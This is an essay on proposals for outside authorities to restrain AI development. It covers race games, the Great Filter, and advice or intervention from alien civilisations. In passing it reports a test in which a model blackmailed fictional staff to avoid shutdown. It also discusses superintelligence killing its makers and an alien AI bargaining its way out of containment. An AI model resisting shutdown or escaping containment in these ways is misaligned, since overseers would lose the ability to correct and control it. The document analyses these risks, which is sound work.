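# External guidance of AI development to prevent civilisational self-destruction

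## What external guidance means and why people propose it

External guidance of AI development means that an authority outside or above the developers and states doing the work steers it. Developers here are the companies and state bodies that train the most capable AI models. Advocates of external guidance doubt that a civilisation able to build machine intelligence will survive doing so without help. A similar worry appears in the film *Contact*, when an astronomer tells a panel the one question she would ask an alien civilisation: "how did you survive this technological adolescence without destroying yourself?" Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opened his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* with that scene and added that he wished humanity had the aliens' answer.

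Amodei wants only advice from the aliens. Later in the essay he describes what he calls the trap: AI is so valuable that a civilisation finds it very hard to restrain. He imagines the same thing happening on thousands of worlds, an idea close to the Great Filter (whatever step makes it rare for matter to become a lasting, visible civilisation). He proposes measures people can take themselves, such as transparency laws and limits on chip exports to authoritarian states. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, observed that these remedies also fit Anthropic's position in the market. That is a fair reason to judge the essay on its arguments and give little weight to its author's standing.

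Other writers want someone to restrain AI development. The most distant candidate is another civilisation, which might send advice or intervene. Next is a set of cosmic norms, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks humanity may have reason to respect. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed a machine overseer, an AI system with the power to monitor and limit the development of other AI systems. Bostrom has also made a case for worldwide policing of dangerous technology. The nearest candidate is an international body, created by treaty, with power over states. National regulation is included for comparison. It is not external guidance in the full sense because a government, though it has authority over the companies on its territory, also competes with other governments in the AI race.

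### The argument in four steps

The case for any of these authorities runs as follows.

1. AI could destroy the civilisation that builds it.
2. The builders cannot restrain themselves.
3. An outside authority could restrain them.
4. That authority would have the right to do so.

A person can accept some of these and reject the rest. In January 2026 Amodei accepted the first as a serious risk and much of the second, and he denied the third where rival states were concerned, because he saw no meaningful way to enforce a halt on them. (By September he was calling for the industry to pace itself.)

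Step one is mostly about superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field that matters. Amodei is concerned because developers grow these systems more than they build them, and do not fully control the result. Models from every major company have misbehaved in testing. In one laboratory experiment, Anthropic's model was told that it faced shutdown and sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the decision. Amodei still rejects the claim that disaster is inevitable, or even probable from first principles. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, is more pessimistic and puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 2,700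 researchers, of whom 38 to 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent likelihood of disasters on a comparable scale. All of these figures are judgements, because there is no record of past cases from which to calculate a rate.

Plenty of informed people doubt step one. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, thinks (as Amodei understands him) that a machine trained to follow instructions would have no source of murderous impulses. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus grants that AI already does harm, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) he dismisses "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". Steven Pinker (2026) also separates AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself imposed the extinction story. Franzen worries about people using AI to oppress and kill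 other people. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* makes the most demanding objection, which is that anyone predicting catastrophe should set out the actual pathway to it, and that the pathway will usually look more like an old risk than a new one. Amodei has no full reply to that, since he holds that the worry needs no specific story. Even if Ball is right about who spread the extinction story, it could still be true. And if Franzen is right, restraint is still a problem, because people could wreck a civilisation with perfectly obedient machines.

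### Two developers and a fine

The second step in the argument is that developers will not hold back even when they would all be better off doing so. A simple game with two developers, A and B, shows how this can happen. Each chooses either to rush or to wait until it has made its system safer. The numbers represent everything each developer cares about, including profit and survival.

| | B waits | B rushes |
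|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 2, B gets 10 |
| A rushes | A gets 10, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If B waits, A gets 10 by rushing and 8 by waiting. If B rushes, A gets 4 by rushing and 2 by waiting. A therefore gets 2 more by rushing, whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both rush and get 4 each, when they could have had 8 each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to wait does not help, because each side still gets 2 more by breaking it.

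If an authority fines each developer 3 for rushing, waiting becomes the better choice whatever the other developer does. When the other waits, a developer gets 8 by waiting and 7 by rushing. When the other rushes, a developer gets 2 by waiting and 1 by rushing. Both therefore wait, and the authority never collects a fine.

That result assumes the authority always catches a developer who rushes. If it catches a rusher with probability *p*, the expected fine is 3*p*, which cancels the gain of 2 only when *p* is greater than 2/3. If *p* is 0.6, the expected fine is 1.8, and both developers still rush. A heavier fine would work with less reliable detection (a fine of 6 requires *p* to be only slightly more than 1/3), but the authority has to find the rusher before a superintelligence escapes control, because no fine would help after that.

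An authority can also punish the innocent, and its mistakes can leave people worse off than having no authority. In *Reflections on the commons* (1990), the opening chapter of her book *Governing the Commons*, the political economist Elinor Ostrom gives the example of two herders who share a meadow. Each herder gains 1 by overgrazing, and the fine is 2. If the authority judges correctly only 70 per cent of the time, both herders overgraze and end up with −1.4 each, compared with 0 if there were no authority. The authority must be right more than 75 per cent of the time before the herders do better by cooperating. In the game of the two developers, the same kind of error raises the required accuracy from two in three to five in six. An authority that was right four times in five would leave both developers rushing, with 1.6 each instead of the 4 they would get with no authority.

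### How well the game fits AI

People dispute whether AI development has this structure. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma in which each country's security is its own capability minus a weighted measure of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone becomes less secure. But the formula for security leaves out the risk of an AI catastrophe, on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and loss of control a later one. The model's pessimistic conclusion therefore depends largely on its assumptions.

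Other writers include the risk of catastrophe in the payoffs and get a different game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start with the payoffs as an advocate of racing would see them: 4 for racing alone, 3 each for mutual restraint, 2 each for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. They lower the value of mutual racing to 1 because it makes catastrophes more likely. They also lower the value of racing alone to 3, because a leader may not be able to dominate its rivals if they can steal its models or sabotage its data centres. Racing is then no longer the dominant choice. They ask readers to rely only on the order of these numbers, which is sensible because nobody has measured them.

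The same correction to the two-developer game would cut the lone rusher's payoff from 10 to 8, and a developer whose rival waits would then do equally well by rushing or waiting. With any larger cut, each developer does best by matching its rival, whether the rival waits or rushes. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this a trust dilemma and treats it as the better model of a race to superintelligence. Both waiting and both rushing are stable outcomes, but both waiting is better, and the developers end up rushing only if they expect each other to rush. An inspector who could show each developer that the other was waiting might therefore be enough to keep both waiting, without any fines.

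Both pictures may be right under different conditions. Roussel and colleagues model two states, assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and vary how bad each state thinks that catastrophe would be, how far apart the two are and how much the winner gains. When the feared loss is large enough, both pause out of self-interest. When it is smaller and the states are nearly level, both race. Between these extremes are a trust dilemma and a case where the leader pauses but the laggard has an incentive to race. Only some of the cases where both race are prisoner's dilemmas. Roussel and colleagues concede that the range of conditions for a mutual pause looks limited at present, though they expect it to grow as fear of losing control spreads.

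*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar result for companies. In its model, two firms choose how fast to advance, while safety research advances at a fixed pace, slower than a firm's top speed. Once the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster can end both firms' profits, and this hazard stays the same or rises as the gap widens. If the hazard is low, the firms race. If it is moderate, racing and restraint are both equilibria. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but restraint still is. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them can build a lead before its rival responds.

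So step two is sometimes true. It is most plausible where builders think the danger is small or the prize is very large, or where they can hide what they are doing. There is reason to doubt self-restraint even without rivalry, because firms may ignore the risk they impose on others. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only their own lost profits. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) gives the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would share the risk. Two firms could make an agreement that suited them both and still run a risk that she would refuse.

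### Restraint from outside, and the right to impose it

Step three raises the question of whether anyone could set up an arrangement and make it work, given the interests of the parties and the time they have. Roussel and colleagues consider a state's self-interest necessary but say it may not be sufficient, since an agreement can also fail because nobody can verify it. Some of the proposed authorities would amount to a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to fend off any threat to its supremacy. Bostrom and colleagues want a singleton kept as a reserve option in case failed coordination would otherwise end in catastrophe. Their reserve options also include intensive global surveillance and the suppression of dangerous knowledge. They assume that superintelligence will arrive and do not argue for it.

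Ostrom gives a reason to consider self-governance first. She objected to the habit of declaring an external ruler the "only" way out of a dilemma, since people can sometimes change the rules themselves. At Alanya in Turkey, about 100 fishers had been fighting over the best spots. They drew up a list of sites, assigned them by lot each September and had every boat move one site along each day. Anyone who cheated would meet the fisher whose turn it was, so the fishers policed the scheme themselves. Ostrom also sketched a game in which herders hire their own enforcer. The two developers could do the same, and either would gain by paying less than 4 for the service, the difference between payoffs of 8 and 4. The comparison with fishing is limited because fishers can see each other's boats, whereas a developer can keep a model secret for months. The Alanya fishers also had more than a decade of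 trial and error to get their rules right.

Step four is about legitimacy, which can mean either the right to rule or the belief among the governed that a body has that right. An authority could have one without the other. The girl in Azerbaijan never accepted the risk that developers expose her to, which is a reason to restrain them, but she never chose the authority that would do so either.

All the proposals rely on steps one and two, but their advocates have different things to defend after that. Those who propose guidance by another civilisation must show that it exists and could act before the damage is done, and then explain why strangers should rule. Cosmic norms have no officials to apply them, so their advocates must explain how humans would learn them, why a developer in a hurry would comply, and what makes them binding. A machine overseer raises the problem in step one again,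 because developers who cannot make a safe AI would have to make the overseer safe. Worldwide policing uses methods that governments already understand, which makes step three easier to defend, but the case then depends heavily on step four. A treaty body has a better claim to consent, at least from the states that join, but states that cannot restrain themselves would first have to agree to create it. National regulation needs no new authority, but it leaves the race between states unchanged.

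Four questions help compare these very different authorities. The first is whether the authority would know who is rushing and which systems are dangerous. The second is whether it would have the power to act in time. Bostrom and colleagues note that international norms and institutions typically take years or decades to build, while Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, fears that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). The third is what would give it the right to rule. The fourth is how much harm its mistakes could do. In the game, a wrongful fine costs a developer 3 and play continues. A singleton that made a mistake might leave nobody able to correct it, a condition known as lock-in.

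## Whether other civilisations were destroyed by their own AI

Humanity has no past cases from which to calculate the risk from AI, but other civilisations could provide some. A few writers think astronomers have detected no signals from other civilisations because civilisations tend to build superintelligence that destroys them. If that were right, it would support the first step in the case for external guidance, that AI could destroy the civilisation that builds it.

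### The Fermi paradox and the Drake equation

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" The galaxy has so many stars that even a modest chance of intelligent life around each one should have produced many civilisations, and the older ones have had plenty of time to spread or send signals. Yet nobody has found a trace of them. This is called the Fermi paradox, but SF Encyclopedia's *Fermi Paradox* rightly notes that it is "not a true logical Paradox", because the observation conflicts only with an expectation, and giving up that expectation removes the problem.

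The expectation usually comes from the Drake equation. The astronomer Frank Drake devised it for a 1961 conference at Green Bank, West Virginia, on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), as Bertolami (2025) recounts in *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology*. It estimates N, the number of civilisations in the Milky Way that others could detect, by multiplying seven terms:

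N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R | stars formed in the galaxy each year |
| fp | fraction of stars that have planets |
| ne | habitable planets per star that has planets |
| fl | fraction of habitable planets on which life appears |
| fi | fraction of those on which intelligence develops |
| fc | fraction of intelligent civilisations that become detectable |
| L | average number of years for which they stay detectable |

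The first six terms of the Drake equation, multiplied together, give the number of new communicating civilisations each year. If that number is 0.1, or one every ten years, and each civilisation lasts 200 years, the galaxy holds 0.1 × 200 = 20 of them at any time. If each lasts a million years, it holds 100,000. Self-destruction affects only L, the time a civilisation lasts.

Nobody knows the values of most terms in the Drake equation. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) collected dozens of published estimates of N, the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, which ranged from 0.0003 to 100 million.

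### Hanson's Great Filter

In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) tried to explain why we see no signs of other civilisations. He listed nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads across the stars: a suitable star system, reproducing molecules such as RNA, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present stage, and an explosion of colonisation. Life seems not to have reached the ninth step around any of the billion trillion stars in the observable past. At least one step must therefore be far harder than it looks, and Hanson called the steps' combined difficulty the Great Filter.

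If the filter's hard step was the origin of life, humanity is already past it, but if it comes between the present stage and colonisation, humanity will almost certainly fail too. Hanson thinks a signal from aliens would be bad news because it would show that the earlier steps are easy and that more of the filter lies ahead.

Hanson also showed how large the filter must be to account for an empty universe. Eleven hurdles that each stopped 99 candidates in 100 would be about enough, letting through one in 10²². One of his eleven is not destroying ourselves soon. If all eleven were equally hard, humanity would have a 1 per cent chance of clearing that one, but equal difficulty is only an illustration. Hanson puts most of the filter in biology, where he thinks people understand the steps least.

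Self-destruction can explain why we see no other civilisations only if almost none escape it. In the example above, if 99 per cent of civilisations died after 200 years and the other 1 per cent lasted a million, the average lifetime would be about 10,200 years. The galaxy would still hold about 1,020 civilisations, nearly all of them old. Sandberg and his co-authors also object to theories in which every civilisation annihilates itself, because we can hardly claim to know such things about aliens when we do not know them about ourselves.

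### Garrett's argument

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), Michael Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, thinks AI could destroy civilisations reliably enough to make them rare. He assumes that other technical civilisations arise in the Milky Way and that all of them develop AI early on. In his scenario, rival groups turn AI into weapons that decide faster than their owners can think, which might escalate a conflict into nuclear war. A civilisation that survives this goes on to develop superintelligence, which would no longer need its makers, might find them a nuisance, and could kill them with an engineered virus.

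A civilisation settled on several planets could lose one and learn from the loss, but Garrett expects superintelligence to come before such settlement. AI is mostly a computing problem and can speed up its own development, whereas energy and materials limit space travel. He thinks superintelligence could be a few decades away and a self-sustaining settlement beyond Earth many decades or even centuries away. He assumes the same order holds everywhere, so nearly every civilisation faces the danger while it still has only one planet.

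From this he puts L at 100 to 200 years. The figure is a guess, based only on our own case, about how long a civilisation has between learning to use radio and being wrecked by AI. His article for The Conversation sets out the calculation more openly. He counts from 1960, when humanity could first exchange signals between the stars, to 2040, his forecast for the arrival of superintelligence, and concludes that the typical lifetime may be under 100 years.

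Garrett then uses the Drake equation, estimating that its first three terms multiply to about 0.1. He estimates that the next three also multiply to 0.1, which he admits is optimistic. Together these give 0.01 new civilisations a year, a tenth of the rate in the example above. If each lasts 100 to 200 years, only one or two exist in the galaxy at a time.

He considers so small a number consistent with the null results from SETI. Radio telescopes sensitive enough for the search see only a small patch of sky at once, and ordinary radio leakage is faint. Sandberg and colleagues cite an estimate that a listener could detect Earth's own leakage from about 18 parsecs, or 59 light years, away. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so astronomers should expect to hear nothing if it contains only one or two civilisations.

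Other assumptions also predict silence. If a new civilisation appeared only once in a million years and lasted a million years, N would again be 1. The short lifetime Garrett gives civilisations is consistent with the silence, but he did not derive it from the silence, and the agreement gives little reason to think civilisations are short-lived rather than that they rarely arise.

### An AI that outlives its makers

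A superintelligence that killed its makers would still exist afterwards. Hanson (2021), in *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news*, defines the Great Filter as whatever stops dead matter from becoming a civilisation "big and visible on astronomical scales". An AI that killed its makers and then spread through the galaxy would have got through that filter. In 1998 Hanson already expected that the fastest colonists might be small, self-reproducing machines.

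Other work on machine expansion makes it harder to explain the silence from other civilisations by supposing that their own AI destroyed them. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) describes AI spreading orders of magnitude faster than the species that built it, in a discussion labelled "speculative at best". *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that self-replicating probes need AI to work, and that a filter that destroys civilisations after they build such probes cannot explain the silence, because the probes would keep operating without their makers.

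Garrett partly concedes this. He writes that a machine civilisation would be especially well adapted to space travel, and in his conclusion he describes calamities that end both the biological civilisation and its machine successor. Nuclear war between automated armies might end both. The engineered virus would leave the AI that released it intact, so it would explain the silence only if that AI then stayed at home or broke down. If anything, then, the silence is evidence against the takeover that worries many AI researchers, in which a superintelligence removes humanity and uses the planet's resources for itself. Miller and Felton, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), apply the same reasoning to friendly AI. They argue that the lack of any trace of an out-of-control AI is evidence that civilisations have not repeatedly tried and failed to build a friendly one. But they add that earlier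 civilisations may have judged the attempt too dangerous.

Hanson's colonists move at nearly the speed of light and overpower any less developed life in their way, so anyone who can ask Fermi's question lives somewhere they have not reached. This limits what their absence here can prove. Other galaxies are a fairer test. A survey of 100,000 galaxies, which Sandberg and colleagues cite, found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85 per cent of the starlight.

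### Other culprits, and a filter in the past

Even if civilisations do die young, astronomical observations don't show what kills them. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, gets short lifetimes without superintelligence. In his model, E is the number of people or groups able to end civilisation, and P is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. The median survival time is then about 0.7 ÷ (E × P). For E, he counted the people who had written at least five papers on genetic techniques over eight years, at most about 180,000. If each has a one in ten million chance per year of releasing a fatal organism, the median civilisation lasts 39 years. If the chance is one in a hundred million, it lasts 390 years.

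After 80 times the median lifetime, only one civilisation in 10²⁴ survives, which is a filter of the size Hanson's argument requires. The calculation holds E and P constant, which assumes that defences never catch up. But the formula applies to any technology that many individuals could misuse, and Garrett's estimates of civilisations' lifetimes fall in much the same range. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes falling populations as another candidate for the filter.

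Sandberg, Drexler and Ord doubt that the apparent absence of other civilisations needs explaining. They object to putting a single best guess into each term of the Drake equation and treating the product as knowledge. In their toy example, the chance of intelligent life at a given star is the product of nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Setting every factor to the midpoint of 0.1 gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 inhabited systems on average, and the chance of it being empty would be less than one in 10⁴³. Drawing each factor at random from its range instead leaves the galaxy empty 21 per cent of the time, because a few low draws can make the product very small.

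"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" puts the chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy at 52 per cent before accounting for the lack of evidence of other civilisations. The calculation uses ranges meant to reflect actual scientific ignorance. It also gives an average of 27 million detectable civilisations in the galaxy, so a high average is compatible with a good chance that we are alone. Accounting for the lack of evidence raises the 52 per cent to between 53 and 99.6, depending on which observations one counts. Failed radio searches raise it by a few points, and the absence of any settlement of the galaxy raises it most.

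The silence of the universe lowers estimates for the origin of life more than estimates of how long civilisations last. The median estimate for the origin of life falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the median lifetime of a civilisation falls by about half at most. "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" therefore concludes that the silence is "only very weak evidence" about whether humanity will soon go extinct. This conclusion depends on deep uncertainty about the past steps and could fail, according to the paper, if that uncertainty shrank below seven orders of magnitude. The paper assumes 200 orders of magnitude for the origin of life alone. Discovering life on Mars that had arisen independently would greatly reduce the uncertainty, and Hanson singled out the same discovery as a threat to optimism.

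An argument from *anthropic* reasoning, which treats one's own existence as evidence, supports the opposite conclusion. *SIA doomsday the filter is ahead* uses the self-indication assumption (SIA), under which people should favour possible worlds that contain more observers like themselves. In a simple example, there are three equally likely worlds with three planets each. In two of them the filter comes before our stage, so only one planet reaches it. In the third the filter comes later, and all three planets reach our stage. Weighting the worlds by the number of civilisations at our stage gives odds of 1:1:3, or a 60 per cent chance that the filter lies ahead. With millions of planets, a later filter becomes close to certain. Philosophers dispute the assumption, and a person who rejects it has no reason to accept these odds. Even for a person who accepts it, the argument doesn't identify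 the filter, and AI is one candidate among several.

### Machines that stay at home or spread quietly

Other civilisations might also have survived and be silent because their AI sensibly decided against filling the galaxy. In May 2026 Sergey Popov published an article in the Russian periodical *Troitsky Variant* that proposed the rationality of AI as an explanation of the Fermi paradox. As Ivliev (2026) summarises it in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Popov expects civilisations to grow too complex for their members to steer, and to hand more of their large decisions to AI. If the wish to fill the galaxy comes mainly from prestige and romance, a rational AI would drop the project.

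Ivliev, an independent researcher, accepts the point about prestige but rejects the conclusion. A rational AI might have no use for an empire but would still need backups, because any single planet or star can be lost. He argues that sending them would take few resources. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a square kilometre of solar collector in space would gather within hours. One launch a year for 10,000 years would reach all of the roughly 10,000 targets within 100 light years. Crossing the whole galaxy at that speed takes about ten million years, a tiny fraction of its age.

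In his formula, a civilisation should send probes if *pV* > *c*, where *p* is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that would end a civilisation without backups, *V* is the value it places on surviving, and *c* is the share of its energy that the programme would use. The formula is loose because it compares a value with a fraction of an energy budget and assumes that the backup would save everything. An AI that turned on its makers might also control their probes.

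Still, Ivliev's argument requires only one old civilisation to have thought this way, whereas Popov's requires nearly all of them to have declined. Since nobody has found a probe, Ivliev infers that no long-lived civilisation within reach of the Solar System ever ran industry in space with AI. He allows that life or intelligence may be rare, so his filter is not evidence of self-destruction either. His paper has no new data, and its prediction is difficult to test because the expansion he describes would be small, slow and hard to see. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) points out that much of the Solar System remains unsearched. Old civilisations might also be deliberately leaving Earth alone (the zoo hypothesis).

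### From the silence to regulation

Garrett ends by calling for strict international regulation of AI and faster progress towards settling other planets. He considers regulation urgent but says it will be "very difficult, if not impossible to achieve", because countries have different priorities, some would bend whatever rules they agreed to, the technology moves faster than the law, and researchers are scattered across the world. His own theory gives a further reason for pessimism, which he does not discuss. If AI destroys nearly every civilisation, many of them must have seen the danger coming, and some presumably passed laws to prevent it. The more confident one is in his theory, the less one should expect from any remedy that an ordinary civilisation would think of.

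The lack of any sign of other civilisations is consistent with their having destroyed themselves but is very weak evidence for it, so the case for regulating AI has to rest on what people can learn about AI on Earth. Nor does it help in choosing an authority to regulate AI, because even if AI did destroy every other civilisation, nobody knows whether they had left their developers alone or put them under a world government. Hanson thinks a civilisation could suppress its tendency to spread only under something like a strong world government, and he counts a permanent ban on colonisation as one way of failing to pass the Great Filter. A civilisation whose rulers had kept it safe on its home planet for a billion years would look the same from Earth as one that had died out.

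## Advice or intervention from another civilisation

An older civilisation that had survived its own dangerous technology could tell humanity how to do the same, or stop us before we made a fatal mistake. The astronomer Carl Sagan gave a hopeful version of this idea in *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1978). He argued that a radio message would be valuable even before anyone decoded it, because its senders' existence would show that a civilisation can live through "technological adolescence". The senders would probably be far ahead of us, since a society slightly behind us would have no radio astronomy. Their message might also contain detailed "prescriptions" for avoiding technological disaster, although Sagan said that nobody could count on this. The problems he had in mind included war, pollution and food shortages, but not AI.

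A message from one survivor would prove that survival is possible, but not how many others had failed. The sender might also be an AI that had outlived its makers. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, uses the term "technologically capable entities" partly because machines could be more common in the galaxy than the species that first built them. A message from a machine would not settle whether its builders had survived.

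Advice might also not restrain anyone. After a general appeal for caution, developers in a prisoner's dilemma would still have the same reason to rush. Instructions for building a safe superintelligence would help more, because developers could then build one safely with less delay. Convincing evidence that AI had killed other civilisations would also help more, since enough fear of catastrophe can put restraint in developers' own interest. But in both cases, developers would have to believe what they were told.

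### Bracewell's probes and the Galactic Club

The Stanford radio scientist Ronald Bracewell (1960), in *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities*, thought a distant civilisation would do better to send a probe to each suitable star than to beam signals at it. About a thousand such stars lie within 100 light years, and few civilisations would keep a powerful transmitter trained on each of them for years. The probe would carry a radio, a computer and a store of information. It would listen for our broadcasts and repeat them to us. If we then repeated them again, the probe could detect our reply and begin a conversation. Bracewell supposed that its makers would already belong to a galaxy-wide chain of civilisations with long experience of newcomers, and that contact would be our "induction" into it.

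He later named this community the Galactic Club. According to daviddarling.info's *Galactic Club*, he suggested that its members may be watching our progress, and that our admission may depend on solving our environmental and political problems first. David Schwartzman of Howard University thinks an end to war and poverty would qualify us. Centauri Dreams' *To Join the 'Galactic Club'* (2010) objects that Schwartzman assumes aliens want much the same things we do. Such a club would also be useless to a civilisation in danger, because it would admit only those that had already saved themselves.

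Bracewell's figures also imply that the more often civilisations destroy themselves, the fewer rescuers there are and the further they have to come. He assumed that a suitable star takes 5 billion years, on average, to produce a technological civilisation. If the galaxy holds 10 million such civilisations, they last 5 million years on average and our nearest neighbour is about 100 light years away. If it holds only a thousand, they last 500 years on average and the nearest is about 2,000 light years away. Bracewell allowed that a few might achieve near-permanence and go looking for others, but with two civilisations collapsing every year, he could not say whether the survivors would still be interested.

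The 1951 film *The Day the Earth Stood Still* popularised a harsher version. A visitor lands in Washington with a robot and explains that a group of planets has given such robots the power to destroy any aggressor. Earth may join the group in peace, but the robots will destroy it if it carries its violence into space. The arrangement protects the other planets from Earth but does not protect people on Earth from one another.

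### Helpers, bystanders and destroyers

In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) tried to cover the whole range of possible outcomes of contact. They gathered those that earlier writers had imagined, added some of their own and sorted them by their effect on humanity. They wanted to help people recognise the pattern of a real encounter, even if its details matched none of the scenarios.

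| Effect on humanity | Examples |
|---|---|
| Beneficial | We merely learn that they exist; they discuss science, advise us on avoiding catastrophe, or help with hunger, poverty and disease; we defeat an attacker |
| Neutral | They hide, live too far away or have no wish to talk; we find them and they are useless or a mild nuisance |
| Harmful on purpose | They eat, enslave or attack us for their own gain; they destroy us for the good of others |
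| Harmful by accident | They bring disease, lose control of an AI or of self-replicating probes, or send information that damages us |

Baum and colleagues give no probabilities and do not estimate how large any benefit or harm would be. They also warn readers not to take the many kinds of harm they describe as evidence that harm is likely.

Baum and colleagues offer reasons to hope for cooperation. Aggressive civilisations may tend to destroy themselves, and if rapid expansion is unsustainable, those that last will have learned to live within their means and will have less need of our resources. This argument extrapolates from human societies to extraterrestrials, which nobody has observed. Baum and colleagues concede that a sustainable civilisation could still expand as fast as its limits allowed and consume Earth in the process. They also think humans could use alien knowledge of physics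 more easily than alien knowledge of society, which would make alien advice less helpful if the main obstacle to safe AI is rivalry between developers.

Baum and colleagues distinguish selfish civilisations from universalist ones. A selfish civilisation values only its own lives, happiness or other goods for their own sake, while a universalist one values these things equally wherever they occur. A universalist civilisation might still destroy humanity if it calculated that our resources would support more life without us. It might also destroy us to protect other civilisations if it saw us as a threat to them. Baum and colleagues think it would strike early, because a civilisation becomes harder to destroy as it expands.

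The prospect of superintelligence makes that last scenario more plausible. One of the accidents they describe involves a well-meaning civilisation that loses control of an AI, which then spreads and kills everyone on Earth. Another civilisation might think humanity is about to cause the same kind of accident. To prevent it, that civilisation could advise us, take control of our laboratories or destroy us, and it might consider destruction the most reliable option. An authority with excellent reasons to stop us building a dangerous AI may still have no reason to keep us alive.

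### Too far away to ask

Crawford's review found no evidence of another civilisation as of June 2026. If one existed 50 light years away, its answer to a question from us would take 100 years to arrive, as Baum and colleagues point out. Sagan guessed that the galaxy might hold a million technical civilisations, which would put the nearest about 300 light years away, so a reply would take 600 years. Garrett expects superintelligence around 2040. A reply to a question sent in 2026 could arrive by then only if it came from within 7 light years, and just four stars other than the Sun are that close.

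Sagan expected messages between civilisations to be one-way. A civilisation that had once benefited from such a message might broadcast one to others without waiting to be asked, so its advice could reach us at any time. But the senders would know nothing about our machines or our politics, and Sagan thought decoding the message would probably take years or decades.

Intervention is harder still, because another civilisation would have to notice the danger and then travel here. A civilisation 50 light years away could now be receiving television broadcasts from 1976, and any craft it sent would take at least another 50 years to arrive. Only something already in the Solar System, such as one of Bracewell's probes, could act in time. Consulting its makers would cause the same delay, so the probe would have to decide for itself. Humanity would then be under the control of a machine whose instructions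 might be thousands of years old.

### Whether to trust the message

Sagan saw little danger in receiving a message, since we could ignore anything we disliked. *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (Hippke and Learned, 2018) is more cautious. It argues that people could safely print a simple picture or text and study it on paper, where only its meaning could do harm, but that a long technical message would need a computer. If the senders had compressed the message, the computer would have to follow their instructions to unpack it, and nobody could be certain beforehand what those instructions would do.

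Hippke and Learned's main example is a message whose senders claim to be friends and offer a library in the form of an AI that answers questions. A cautious government runs it on an isolated computer on the Moon, with bombs ready to destroy it. The AI offers a cure for cancer in return for a little more computing power, and there is no obvious point at which to stop trading. A guard whose daughter is dying may be tempted to release it. If the news gets out, voters may demand its release. Hippke and Learned conclude that an AI with some chance of escaping in each period will eventually get out. With a 1 per cent chance each year, it would have a 63 per cent chance of escaping within a century. This assumes that the experiment continues indefinitely. A government could ask a few questions and then destroy the computer, if it could resist further offers.

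Hippke and Learned still "strongly encourage" people to read an incoming message because they believe the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large, though they have no figures for either. Both would depend heavily on the kind of advice. Mathematicians could check a proof about safe AI line by line without trusting the sender, but they could not check a finished superintelligence that way. Developers skilled enough to do so would need little help from the aliens.

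Humanity would also be less free to ignore a message than Sagan supposed. If the signal kept repeating, anyone with suitable equipment could record it, and Hippke and Learned accept that containment would then be impossible. A developer who thought the message held the design of a powerful AI would have reason to rush to build it before anyone else, and every other developer would know this. Crawford asks who could legitimately decide for Earth. The International Academy of Astronautics has principles for such a discovery, which include reporting it to the UN Secretary-General, but they are voluntary. Humanity might therefore need a global authority of its own before it could safely take advice from another civilisation.

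*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, an online essay, draws on the AI researcher Paul Christiano to argue that a civilisation about to be destroyed by its own AI should be willing to run an alien one. A hostile alien AI would make things no worse, and a friendly one might save it. On this argument, humanity should run the alien system if it is more likely to be friendly than we are to survive our own AI. Someone who gives humanity a 90 per cent chance of survival should therefore be nearly certain that the alien system is friendly before running it, while someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent needs only slight trust in the aliens. Even an alien AI that faithfully served its makers, however, might have no regard for us.

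### The zoo hypothesis and the case for leaving us alone

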